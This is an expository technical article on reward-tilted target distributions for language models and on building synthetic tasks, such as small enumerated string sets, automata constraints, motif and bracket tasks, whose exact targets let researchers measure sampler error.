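# Synthetic text tasks with exactly known reward-tilted targets

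## Reward-tilted text distributions and why their exact form is usually unknown

A reward-tilted text distribution adjusts the probabilities that a language model assigns to texts according to a reward that scores each text. Texts with high scores become more probable, texts with low scores become less probable, and texts with equal scores keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Developers aim at such a distribution, often without naming it, when they fine-tune a chatbot on human ratings or force a model's output into a fixed data format. The formula for the distribution is known, but nobody can compute its probabilities for a full-sized model, so researchers can't tell exactly how close these methods come to it. Synthetic text tasks are test problems small or regular enough that a computer can work out the correct probability of any text, which lets researchers compare a method's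 output with the right answer.

### From a language model to a target

A language model works on tokens: the words, word pieces and punctuation marks of a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, its prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these next-token probabilities:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

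Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and a special end token 0.05 after "the cat". The complete text "the cat" then has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. To sample a text, we draw a token from the model, append it, and repeat until we draw the end token. The unmodified model is called the base model, written p.

A reward r(y) is a number attached to a finished text. It may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) covers both cases with one formula. The first step is to turn the reward into a tilt, a non-negative weight for each complete text. The usual choice is exp(r(y)/β), where β is a positive number that sets how weakly the reward pulls. The target is then

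target(y) = p(y) · tilt(y) / Z

Here Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of p(y) · tilt(y) over all possible texts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model gives each of the eight three-bit strings probability 1/8, the reward is the number of 1s, and β is set so that each additional 1 doubles the tilt. Then Z is 27/8, the probability of 111 rises from 1/8 to 8/27 (about 0.30), and the probability of 000 falls to 1/27. Halving β raises the probability of 111 to 64/125, just over half. The convention for β varies between papers, which matters when comparing them. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β means a stronger tilt.

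### Why the exponential form, and how constraints fit in

The exponential tilt follows from a common training objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting a chatbot to people's ratings, trains a distribution q to earn a high average reward without moving far from the base model p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far q is from p. It is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over texts y drawn from q. The objective is the average reward under q minus β · KL(q‖p).

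Taking logarithms in the definition of the target gives r(y) = β log(target(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of the reward, and the terms in p cancel:

average reward − β · KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖target)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals the target and negative otherwise, so only the target maximises the objective. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the argument requires only that Z is finite and that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Dymetman traces the result through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

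Without the KL term, the best q would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the tilt as the evidence.

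Some requirements are either met or not, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The tilt is then 1 for a text that satisfies the constraint and 0 for one that does not, and the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. Texts that violate the constraint have probability 0, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), the base model is again uniform over three-bit strings, and the constraint is that a string contains exactly one 1. Three strings qualify (001, 010 and 100), so Z is 3/8 and the target gives each of them probability 1/3.

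A 0/1 tilt removes invalid texts entirely, while a 0/1 reward inside the exponential leaves them some probability. With a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for invalid ones, exp(r/β) gives invalid texts a weight of 1, and their probability goes to zero only in the limit as β goes to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the conditioned distribution as the natural target for such rewards, but one that the standard objective cannot aim at directly.

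### Why Z is out of reach

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, texts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of one sentence. A computer that scored a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years to score them all.

Some enormous sums have short formulas. When the three-bit reward example is extended to strings of any length n, Z is (3/2)ⁿ. But a real language model's next-token probabilities may depend on all the preceding text in ways that no formula summarises. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing Z exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Their proof uses only the constraint that the text must end at a given length. In their construction, the model first produces random bits, which stand for true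 and false values of the formula's variables. The text ends at once if those values satisfy the formula and runs on for one more token if they do not. The probability of the shorter length is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly would also give the number of solutions.

This is a worst-case result, so some cases can still be easy. Pachet and Roy note that if the base model has only a limited memory of its past, as a finite-state Markov model does, and the constraints are similarly simple, the sum breaks up into small reusable pieces. Synthetic tasks either use these easy cases or keep the number of texts small enough for a computer to list them all.

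Z can also be estimated by averaging the tilt over texts drawn from the base model, but the estimate converges slowly when good texts are rare. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) put the probability that Qwen3-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, produces a correctly balanced string of brackets at about 10⁻⁷ on one of their tasks. Ten million draws would yield one valid string on average, and estimating Z to within about ten per cent would take about a billion draws.

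What remains available is the ratio of two texts' target probabilities. Z appears in both and cancels, and several samplers depend on that.

### The value function

Sampling from the target one token at a time, as one does from the base model, is difficult because the tilt depends on the finished text, but each token must be chosen before the text is finished. It requires the value function, which is the expected tilt of the finished text if the base model completes the current prefix. For a constraint, this is the probability that the base model's completion will satisfy it.

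To see how it enters, add up the target probabilities of all texts that begin with a prefix s. The sum is p(s) · value(s) / Z. Dividing the sum for s followed by token t by the sum for s alone removes Z and leaves

target(t | s) = p(t | s) · value(s + t) / value(s)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the rule for sampling is

target(next token | prefix) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · value(prefix plus token)

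where ∝ means "proportional to". In the task with exactly one 1, two of the four continuations of a first 0 are valid, and one of the four continuations of a first 1. The values are 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying each by the base probability of 1/2 gives 1/4 and 1/8, and rescaling gives 2/3 and 1/3. Those are the right proportions, because two of the three valid strings start with 0.

Zhao and colleagues call this object the optimal twist, Nie and colleagues call it future validity, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls it the survival probability. The identity itself appears as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory.

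This does not make the sum easier to compute, because the value of the empty prefix is Z and each longer prefix requires its own sum over all possible continuations. The value of a prefix is also the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. On a small task, a computer can apply this recursion backwards from the finished texts, but on a real model it branches 50,000 ways at each step. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that a sampler without accurate values for partial texts needs, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of steps, even to come moderately close to the target.

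### The families of sampler

A sampler is any procedure meant to draw texts from the target, and its output law is the distribution of the texts it actually produces. The families of samplers differ mainly in how they work without Z and the value function.

Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model and keeps each with a probability proportional to its tilt. For a constraint, this means discarding the invalid texts. The kept texts follow the target exactly, but each valid text takes 1/Z draws on average.

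At each generation step, local masking removes the next tokens that would rule out a valid ending and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Many tools for producing structured data use it because it is fast. Nie and colleagues show that it is equivalent to giving every permitted token a value of 1.

Token-by-token guidance multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the value function, often from a small neural network trained on the base model's completions. If the values are exact, this is the identity above and it samples from the target. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the values are slightly wrong in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

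Importance sampling draws complete texts from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, then picks among them with weights equal to the ratio of target to proposal probability. Sequential Monte Carlo applies this idea during generation. It extends a population of partial texts in parallel, repeatedly copying those with high weights and dropping the others.

Markov chain methods start from one text and repeatedly propose changes to it, accepting or rejecting each by a rule that makes the chain converge to the target distribution. In Metropolis–Hastings, the best-known version, the rule uses only the ratio of two target probabilities and the probabilities of proposing the move and its reverse. Rohatgi and colleagues' chain adds tokens to the end of a partial text and sometimes erases them.

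Best-of-n draws n texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. A soft version chooses one of the n at random, with higher-reward texts more likely to be chosen. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes both as approximations to the target that need only samples and their scores.

Fine-tuned samplers do the extra computation during training, which adjusts the base model's parameters until ordinary sampling comes close to the target. Generating text then takes no more computation than it did with the base model, but the training procedure and the model's form limit how closely the samples can match the target.

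### Distance from the target

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no text in common. In the task with exactly one 1, local masking produces the string 100 with probability 1/2, while its target probability is 1/3, so the TV is 1/6.

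KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL, KL(target‖output law), averages over texts from the target and is large when the sampler misses texts that the target contains. Reverse KL, KL(output law‖target), averages over the sampler's own texts and is large when the sampler produces texts that are rare under the target. A sampler that returns only 001 and 010, in equal shares, has an infinite forward KL, because it never produces 100, and a reverse KL of 0.41. A sampler that returns the invalid string 000 one time in a hundred and otherwise draws from the target has a forward KL of about 0.01 and an infinite reverse KL.

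The choice between them is partly a matter of convenience. Reverse KL needs samples only from the model in training, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason standard reinforcement learning uses it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that reverse KL is no longer a useful measure under a hard constraint, because an ordinary language model gives every text some probability, including the forbidden ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL in either direction guarantees a small TV.

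Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways a steered model can go wrong. The target may not express what people wanted, or the sampler may not reach the target. With a real model, the two are hard to tell apart. If a fine-tuned chatbot gives monotonous answers, the reward may favour monotony, or the training may have lost variety that the target contains. The measurement may also be wrong, because the distance from a target that can't be computed can only be estimated. When a task has an exactly known target, the reward is correct by definition and estimates of the distance can be checked against its true value, so any remaining gap is the sampler's error.

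In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the base model is uniform over strings of a, b and c, and the constraint forbids c, so the target is uniform over strings of a and b. The researchers ran token-by-token guidance and their backtracking chain with the same kind of learned value function. They gave both samplers the true constraint at the last position, so every output was valid. The two samplers would have scored the same on a count of valid outputs, but their KL divergences from the target differed, and the gap widened as the strings grew longer.

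## Short sequences and small vocabularies: listing every text

The most direct way to get an exact target is to keep the set of texts small enough for a computer to list them all. A vocabulary of V symbols and a fixed length H give V^H strings, and the target can be computed from its definition by arithmetic on the full list. Two symbols at length 20 and four symbols at length 10 both give 1,048,576 strings. Storing one number for each takes about eight megabytes, so memory is not a problem at that size. With two symbols, each extra position doubles the list, which has more than a billion entries at length 30.

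### From the list to the target

The computer works with logarithms throughout. For each string y it adds the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities, which gives log p(y). Over the whole list the probabilities should sum to 1. It pays to check this before bringing in the reward, because a mistake in the base model is hard to spot once the tilt has changed every number. The computer then adds the logarithm of the tilt, which is r(y)/β for an exponential tilt. Under a constraint, an invalid string has a tilt of 0, so the builder can simply leave it out. Write a(y) for the resulting total and m for the largest of these totals. Then

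log Z = m + log Σ exp(a(y) − m)

log target(y) = a(y) − log Z

The first line is the log-sum-exp formula. Subtracting m and adding it back doesn't change the result mathematically, but without this step the terms can become too large or too small to compute. With a reward of 1 and a β of 0.001, the tilt is e^1000, which is too large for a double-precision number, while e^−800 rounds to zero. Subtracting m makes the largest term exactly 1, which prevents the sum from overflowing or rounding to zero.

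If the base model is a neural network, calls to the network take far more compute than the arithmetic. One call on a prefix returns the probabilities of every possible next symbol, so strings with the same beginning can share it. These calls are usually organised in a trie, a tree in which each node is a prefix and each branch adds a symbol. For binary strings of length 20, the trie has 1,048,575 prefixes that still need a next symbol, whereas scoring each string separately would require almost 21 million next-symbol distributions. Four symbols at length 10 give the same number of strings but only 349,525 such prefixes, so the larger vocabulary needs about a third as many calls.

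The trie also yields the value function, computed backward from the tilts of the complete strings to the empty prefix. The value at the empty prefix should agree with the Z from the log-sum-exp formula. The value function provides an exact sampler to compare other samplers with, and exact values to check any learned value function against.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses only 27 strings, which are all the strings of length 3 that three symbols can form. It counts a string as valid if its first and last symbols are the same, as they are in nine of the strings. With only 27 strings, a computer can calculate the fine-tuning objective and its gradient exactly, so sampling noise during training cannot explain a bad result.

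### The seventeen strings

The running example is a small task whose constraint comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired that constraint with a uniform base model, which makes every quantity a simple fraction.

The texts are the 32 binary strings of length five, and the base model gives each a probability of 1/32. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. A string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s. The valid strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, which makes 17 in all. The tilt is 1 for these and 0 for the other 15, so

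Z = 17 × 1/32 = 17/32

and the target gives each valid string a probability of (1/32)/(17/32) = 1/17.

To sample from this target one symbol at a time, we need the value of each possible first symbol. After a 1, every completion is valid, so the value is 1. After a 0, the remaining four symbols must all be 0, which happens with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Multiplying by the base probabilities and dividing by the total, 17/32, gives the target's first step:

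| First symbol | Base probability | Value | Base × value | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 |

The list confirms the result, since only one of the 17 equally likely strings starts with 0.

Only this first step is difficult. After a 1, both symbols have a value of 1 at every later position, so the base model's even split is already correct. After a 0, only one continuation is possible. A sampler that gets the first symbol right and respects the constraint will therefore match the target exactly. A sampler that checks only whether a symbol is permitted gets no signal to move the first symbol's probability away from 1/2.

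### When a formula replaces the list

We don't need to list every text, at any length, if the base model draws each symbol independently and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each position. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the tilt and the target both split into one factor per position. We can then sum over the symbols at each position separately and multiply the results to get Z.

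Take uniform bits with a tilt of e^(b · number of 1s). At each position, a 0 contributes 1/2 and a 1 contributes e^b/2, so

Z = ((1 + e^b)/2)^H

and under the target each bit is 1 with probability e^b/(1 + e^b), independently of the rest. The three-bit example in the introduction is the case e^b = 2 and H = 3. Rohatgi and colleagues use b = 1 in one of their examples. After h symbols, the value of a prefix is then ((1 + e)/2)^(H−h) · e^(number of 1s so far), and the correct probability of a 1 is about 0.73 at every step.

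Such a task lets a researcher check a sampler at lengths of hundreds or thousands of symbols, but it may be too easy to reveal much. The correct next-symbol probabilities never depend on the preceding text, so a fine-tuned model can reach the target by learning a single number, and a guided sampler can ignore how the text might continue. A task with a hard constraint can be just as easy. In Rohatgi and colleagues' task with the forbidden letter c, the letters a and b have the same value after any valid prefix, so removing c at each step and rescaling the remaining probabilities samples from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues still had a reason to choose this task, because any error must come from the learned value function.

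Earlier theoretical work comparing best-of-n with the tilted target also assumed independent tokens and an additive reward. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) call this a toy setting that does not represent the outputs of practical language models. They let each symbol depend on the previous one and attach rewards to adjacent pairs. The target no longer factorises by position, but it is still a Markov chain, meaning that each symbol depends only on the one before. Its transition probabilities change with position because the value of a symbol depends on how many more follow. Far from the end of a long string, these probabilities approach fixed values. Z still takes little compute, since it can be found by repeated multiplication with a small matrix, a simple form of dynamic programming.

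Another way to make a task harder is to make its values hard to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a task in which the value at many positions is a parity function, which depends on whether a count of earlier symbols is odd or even. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are known to learn such functions poorly. At other positions the text reveals the latest parity, so a learned value function can detect a bad choice only after the sampler has made it.

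### A fixed menu scored by a pretrained model

Listing every string is impossible for a real model, but under a 0/1 tilt only the valid strings contribute to Z. If the constraint allows only a few, the builder can list them all, score each with the real model, and divide each probability by their total.

Nie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and JSON records. Each of their five tasks fixes the record's layout and lists the allowed entries for its fields. The tasks allow 3, 4, 18, 24 and 2,000 strings. Each string reports a status in the smallest task and combines a flag with a numeric code in the largest. The researchers put the valid strings into a trie of tokens and queried the model at every prefix. The trie for the 2,000 strings had 4,232 nodes, or just over two per string, because so much of the text repeats from one record to the next.

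The resulting target is exact for that model and that prompt, and it can be far from uniform. In the task with 24 strings, which combine a request method with a path, one string has 55.4% of the probability. In the task with three strings, the status "error" has about 9%. Changing the prompt changes the base model's probabilities, so the builder must recompute the target. Nie and colleagues repeated their four smaller tasks with three prompt wordings to check that their conclusions did not depend on the wording.

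Park and colleagues' original version of the 17-string task also uses a real model. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, for a binary string that ends with a 1, and its output did so about 90% of the time. The constraint allows 00000, but this string doesn't follow the prompt because it ends with a 0, so the target should give it far less than 1/17 and favour the eight valid strings that start and end with a 1.

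The method also works for graded rewards if the tilt is 0 for every string outside the list of allowed strings. The builder could allow the 2,000 records and favour those with low codes. A graded reward that gives every other text a positive weight would again require a sum over all texts, which nobody can compute.

### Where a text ends and how it splits into tokens

Strings of fixed length need no end-of-text symbol, but a pretrained model's outputs vary in length, so the probability of a complete text must include the probability of that symbol. Multiplying only the probabilities of the text's other tokens gives the probability that the model's output begins with that text.

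The difference can change which of two texts is more likely under the target. Park and colleagues illustrate their task with made-up but plausible next-symbol probabilities. The model produces 00000 with five steps of probability 0.45 each, and 11111 with one step of 0.45 and four of 0.3. On these numbers alone, 00000 is about five times as likely as 11111. But the end-of-text symbol has a probability of 10⁻⁸ after 00000, which breaks the prompt's rule, and 0.3 after 11111. With that symbol included, 11111 is almost six million times as likely as 00000.

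If some valid strings are the beginnings of others, leaving out the end symbol also counts some texts twice. For example, an output of 110 would count toward both "11" and "110". JSON records do not have this problem, because the closing bracket marks the end of the record. For these records, the builder may include the end symbol or leave it out, but has to stop the samplers by the same rule.

Another complication is that a pretrained model can usually produce the same text as several different token sequences. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "the" is a single token, but "t" followed by "he" and "th" followed by "e" spell the same word. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of ways to build "Hello, world". The tokeniser, which converts training text into tokens, always produces the same one, called the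 canonical tokenisation. The others never appear in training, but the model still gives each of them a small probability.

The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. If the builder scores only the canonical ones, the probabilities of all possible strings add up to less than 1. The error is usually small, since the canonical tokenisation holds most of a string's probability, as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports. But a test with an exact target should not contain an error of unknown size. For short strings, the builder can list all the tokenisations and add up their probabilities.

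The alternative is to define the texts as token sequences and make canonical tokenisation part of the constraint, a kind of conditioning that Vieira and colleagues study. This requirement is another 0/1 tilt, and its Z is the probability that the model's output is canonical. Dividing by the correct Z makes the target exact again, with only one path through the trie for each string. The samplers must follow the same definition, because a sampler that writes "the" as "t" and "he" produces text that looks valid but a token sequence that has zero probability under the target.

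### Choosing what the task should test

Whether a task needs a better sampler than rejection sampling depends on Z, the probability of meeting the constraint. In the 17-string task, rejection sampling finds a valid string in about two draws, so the task is good for explaining an error but poor for comparing the efficiency of samplers. A task with a rare reward is closer to the cases in which people want a better sampler, but it can leave a learned value function with no successful examples to train on. The builder can set Z by choosing how many strings are valid if the base model is uniform, but with any other base model that number can be a misleading guide to Z.

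In a family of tasks from Nie and colleagues, a binary string may contain at most a given number of 1s, and the base model draws each bit independently but favours 1s. At length 20, with at most ten 1s and a probability of 0.62 for each 1, 59% of all strings are valid but Z is only 0.19. At length 30, with at most fifteen 1s and a probability of 0.7, 57% are valid and Z is about 0.017. The target does not factorise, even though the base model's bits are independent, because the limit applies to all the positions jointly.

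The choice between a graded tilt and a 0/1 tilt depends partly on the samplers under test. Local masking needs the hard constraint of a 0/1 tilt, because it has nothing to remove when every text is allowed. A hard constraint also makes a sampler's mistakes easy to count. A graded tilt gives every text some probability, so the KL divergence is finite in both directions for samplers that can also produce every text. It also suits fine-tuning methods with an exponential target.

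A 0/1 reward inside the exponential lies between the two, but the meaning of β then depends on how rare valid texts are. Suppose the builder wants 90% of the target's probability on valid texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the required setting as

1/β = log(0.9/0.1) + log((1 − v)/v)

where v is the base model's probability of producing a valid text. If v is 0.1, β must be about 0.23, and if v is 0.5, about 0.45. In the 17-string task, v is 17/32 and β comes out at 0.48. A series of tasks with the same β and different base models therefore varies two things at once. Fixing the target's share of valid texts avoids this, and with a complete list of texts the builder knows v exactly.

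A task with several high-reward groups, separated by low-reward texts, tests whether a sampler finds every group and visits each in the right proportion. A task with a single group is easier to interpret but cannot test this. Whether groups count as separated depends on how the sampler moves. In the 17-string task, 00000 and 10000 differ in one symbol, so a Markov chain that changes one symbol at a time can step between them, but a sampler that writes from left to right without revising cannot switch after choosing the first symbol. In the 27-string task, the nine valid strings form three groups of three by first symbol, and moving between groups requires changing the first and last symbols together. A chain that changes one symbol at a time and accepts only valid strings therefore never leaves the group it starts in.

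The base model can be written by hand or trained. A hand-written model takes almost no compute to evaluate and lets the builder choose where the difficulty lies, but a uniform one can hide the problem under study. Local masking would solve the 27-string task perfectly with a uniform base model, because the first two symbols can be anything and the third has only one permitted choice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses a version with random next-symbol probabilities, which make some beginnings more likely than others to end validly. The base model's overall probability of a valid string is about 0.35.

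A model built by counting symbols in a small training set is learned from data, but a person can still check it by hand. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) gives an example with the integers 0 to 6. The text so far is 0, 1, and the model must add two more symbols, ending in 4. In the training sequences, 0, 1 is followed by 2 ten times and by 3 eleven times, so the base probabilities are 10/21 and 11/21. After 2, the next symbol is always 4, while after 3 it is 4 in only one of eleven cases. The values of 2 and 3 are therefore 1 and 1/11, and the target gives 2 a probability of 10/11, although 3 is slightly more likely under the base model.

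A neural network trained on real or artificial text has dependencies and weaknesses that nobody designed, which makes results from it more convincing but harder to explain. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on balanced strings of 32 brackets in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. It completed familiar beginnings almost perfectly but did much worse on beginnings with many round brackets. There were too many possible texts to estimate the KL divergence from the target, so the researchers used substitute measures.

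Even when every text can be listed, a trained base model can make the task almost trivial. Nie and colleagues listed all 988 balanced strings of one bracket type with at most 16 symbols and at most three levels of nesting. With a small artificial base model, the target's strings had an average length of 2.77. With Qwen3-8B, the empty string had all but about two ten-billionths of the target's probability, so a sampler that always returned it would have scored almost perfectly. This happened because the model was far more likely to stop immediately than to write any other balanced string.

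## Grammars and automata: computing the target by dynamic programming

Listing every text repeats a lot of work, because many prefixes allow the same continuations. In the 17-string task, any prefix that starts with 1 may continue in any way, so 10, 11 and 1011 all have a value of 1. If we know in advance which prefixes are interchangeable, the computer can calculate one value for the whole group and reuse it, which is called dynamic programming. The number of groups often grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of texts grows exponentially, so we can compute the target exactly even for sets of strings too large for any computer to list.

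### Running two machines on one string

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between states. Its current state is its only record of what it has read. To check a constraint, we mark some states as accepting and count a string as valid if the automaton finishes in one of them. A probabilistic automaton assigns each possible next symbol a probability that depends only on the current state, so it can serve as the base model.

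We run the two machines side by side on the same string. A joint state (s, q) pairs the base model's state s with the constraint's state q. Two prefixes of equal length that reach the same joint state have the same valid continuations with the same probabilities, and therefore the same value. For strings of fixed length n, the computer works backward from the end:

valueₙ(s, q) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

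valueₜ(s, q) = Σ p(a | s) · valueₜ₊₁(s′, q′)

The sum runs over the symbols a, and s′ and q′ are the states that follow once the machines have read a. The value of the starting joint state is Z. To draw an exact sample, we begin there and choose each symbol a with probability

p(a | s) · valueₜ₊₁(s′, q′) / valueₜ(s, q)

This is the sampling rule from the introduction, with a table lookup in place of a sum over all continuations. The new probabilities define another probabilistic automaton, which generates the target directly.

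In the 17-string task, the constraint has two live states after the first symbol, "anything" and "zeros only". With k symbols left, "anything" has value 1 and "zeros only" has value (1/2)ᵏ. The same two states work for any length n, and Z is 1/2 + (1/2)ⁿ, or 17/32 when n is 5. At length 1,000 there are more than 10³⁰⁰ valid strings, but the recursion needs only a few thousand steps.

Constraints that involve counting need more states. In Nie and colleagues' task, which allows at most fifteen 1s in 30 bits, the joint state consists of the position and the number of 1s so far. There were 496 states for 614,429,672 valid strings, and the backward pass took less than a millisecond. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.7 under the base model but only 0.482 under the target, because starting with a 1 leaves at most fourteen for the remaining bits.

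### Entropy and texts of any length

The same machinery gives the target's entropy, which is the average of −log target(y) over texts drawn from the target. Entropy is useful in a test because a sampler's average −log probability on target texts can never fall below it, and the excess is exactly the forward KL. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, prove the recursion

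H(q) = Σ w · (−log w + H(q′))

Here q is a state of the automaton that generates the target, w is the probability of a transition out of q, and q′ is the state it leads to. The first term in the bracket measures how surprising the next symbol is, and the second is the entropy of everything after it. In the 17-string task, the target starts with 0 with probability 1/17, after which nothing is left to chance. Otherwise four free bits follow, with an entropy of log 16. The sum is

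(1/17) · log 17 + (16/17) · (log(17/16) + log 16) = log 17

which is right for 17 equally likely strings. Putting 1 in place of −log w turns the recursion into one for the average length.

If the length is fixed, one backward pass is enough. An automaton with loops can produce texts of any length, so Parshakova and colleagues set every H to zero and repeat the update until the values converge. Their recursion requires a deterministic automaton, in which the current state and symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, several paths can produce the same string, and the recursion computes the entropy of the paths rather than of the strings.

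Z can also be exact when there are infinitely many texts. Suppose the base model writes a with probability 0.4, writes b with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.2, and the constraint requires an even number of b's. Write E for the value after an even number and O for the value after an odd number. Then

E = 0.2 + 0.4E + 0.4O

O = 0.4E + 0.4O

The solution is E = 0.6 and O = 0.4, so Z = 0.6. The entropy recursion gives 4.15 nats. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) gives the general form for larger automata. The values are (I − M)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix M holds the total probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the vector e holds the probability of ending at each state.

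### Thirty bits and a motif

Parshakova and colleagues used automata to build a task with a rare constraint. The base model produces 30 fair bits, and a valid string must contain a given motif. They tried several motifs of 10 to 14 bits, including the 14-bit motif 10001011111000.

The constraint automaton has 15 states, numbered by how many bits of the motif the text has matched so far. A wrong bit can leave it partway through the motif. For example, the motif bit after 100010 is a 1. If a 0 comes instead, the text ends in 100, which is the beginning of the motif, so the automaton moves to state 3. State 14 is accepting, and the automaton stays there once it has found the motif. Pairing the automaton state with the position in the string gives 360 reachable joint states, compared with more than a billion 30-bit strings.

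Every valid string has the same base probability, so the target is uniform and its entropy is the logarithm of the number of valid strings. The builder can also count these strings by hand to test the program. Parshakova and colleagues report the entropy but not the count, so the count below is a separate calculation.

The motif can start at 17 positions, each of which leaves 16 bits free:

17 · 2¹⁶ = 1,114,112

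This total counts a string twice if it contains two copies of the motif. Two copies can overlap only in the four bits 1000, which both begin and end the motif. An overlapping pair takes up 24 bits, so it has seven possible positions and leaves six bits free, which makes 7 · 2⁶ = 448 strings. Two separate copies take up 28 bits. The other two bits can go before, between or after them in six ways and take four pairs of values, which makes 24 strings. Three copies do not fit. The number of valid strings is therefore

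17 · 2¹⁶ − 472 = 1,113,640

Dividing the 1,113,640 valid strings by 2³⁰ gives a Z of about 0.00104, so rejection sampling needs about 960 draws for each valid string. The entropy is log 1,113,640, or 13.92 nats. Parshakova and colleagues report entropy per symbol and count the end mark as a symbol, so they divide by 31 and get 0.449. Dividing by 30 would give 0.464, so a comparison that mixed the two conventions would show a false error.

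A second version of the task draws 90% of its strings from those with the motif and 10% from those without it. The same count gives an entropy of 0.482 per symbol, which again matches the paper. This mixture is also the target of an exponential tilt with a 0/1 reward. By the formula in the previous section, β must be about 0.11 for 90% of the strings to have the motif.

### Rewards for substrings

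The recursion handles graded rewards too, as long as the reward builds up step by step. We multiply each transition by the tilt that it earns:

valueₜ(s, q) = Σ p(a | s) · g(q, a) · valueₜ₊₁(s′, q′)

where g(q, a) is the factor for reading a in state q, and every final state has a value of 1. Suppose each occurrence of 11 in three fair bits doubles the tilt. The state needs to record only whether the last bit was a 1. Working backward gives a Z of 13/8. A full list confirms this, since five of the eight strings have a tilt of 1, two have a tilt of 2, and 111, which contains 11 twice, has a tilt of 4. The target therefore gives 111 a probability of 4/13.

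Takhanov and Kolmogorov (2012), in *Inference algorithms for pattern-based CRFs on sequence data*, treat the general case, in which any set of patterns can have rewards or penalties, which may depend on position. The state is the longest ending of the text so far that could begin a pattern. Their algorithm computes Z in time proportional to the string's length times the combined length of the patterns. Earlier methods were slower by a factor of the alphabet's size, which would matter for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. After preprocessing, each exact sample takes time proportional to its length.

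A builder can therefore reward some phrases and penalise others in long strings and still compute the target exactly. The recursion cannot use a reward from a neural network that takes the whole text as input, because that reward has no such structure.

### Balanced brackets

Nested structures need a record of what is still open. For one type of bracket, the record is just a number, the current depth. A Dyck language with a maximum depth therefore needs only a few constraint states, and a limit on length makes it finite. With at most three levels of nesting, the numbers of balanced strings are as follows:

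| Pairs of brackets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 89 | 233 | 610 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 56 | 145 | 378 | 988 |

The running totals match Nie and colleagues' 145 strings of up to 12 symbols and 988 of up to 16. The entry for four pairs is easy to check by hand, because only one of the 14 balanced strings, the one with all four pairs nested, is too deep. From one pair onward, the counts are every second Fibonacci number. A program that lists or samples these strings should reproduce these counts, and a wrong total usually means that it mishandles the empty string or one of the limits.

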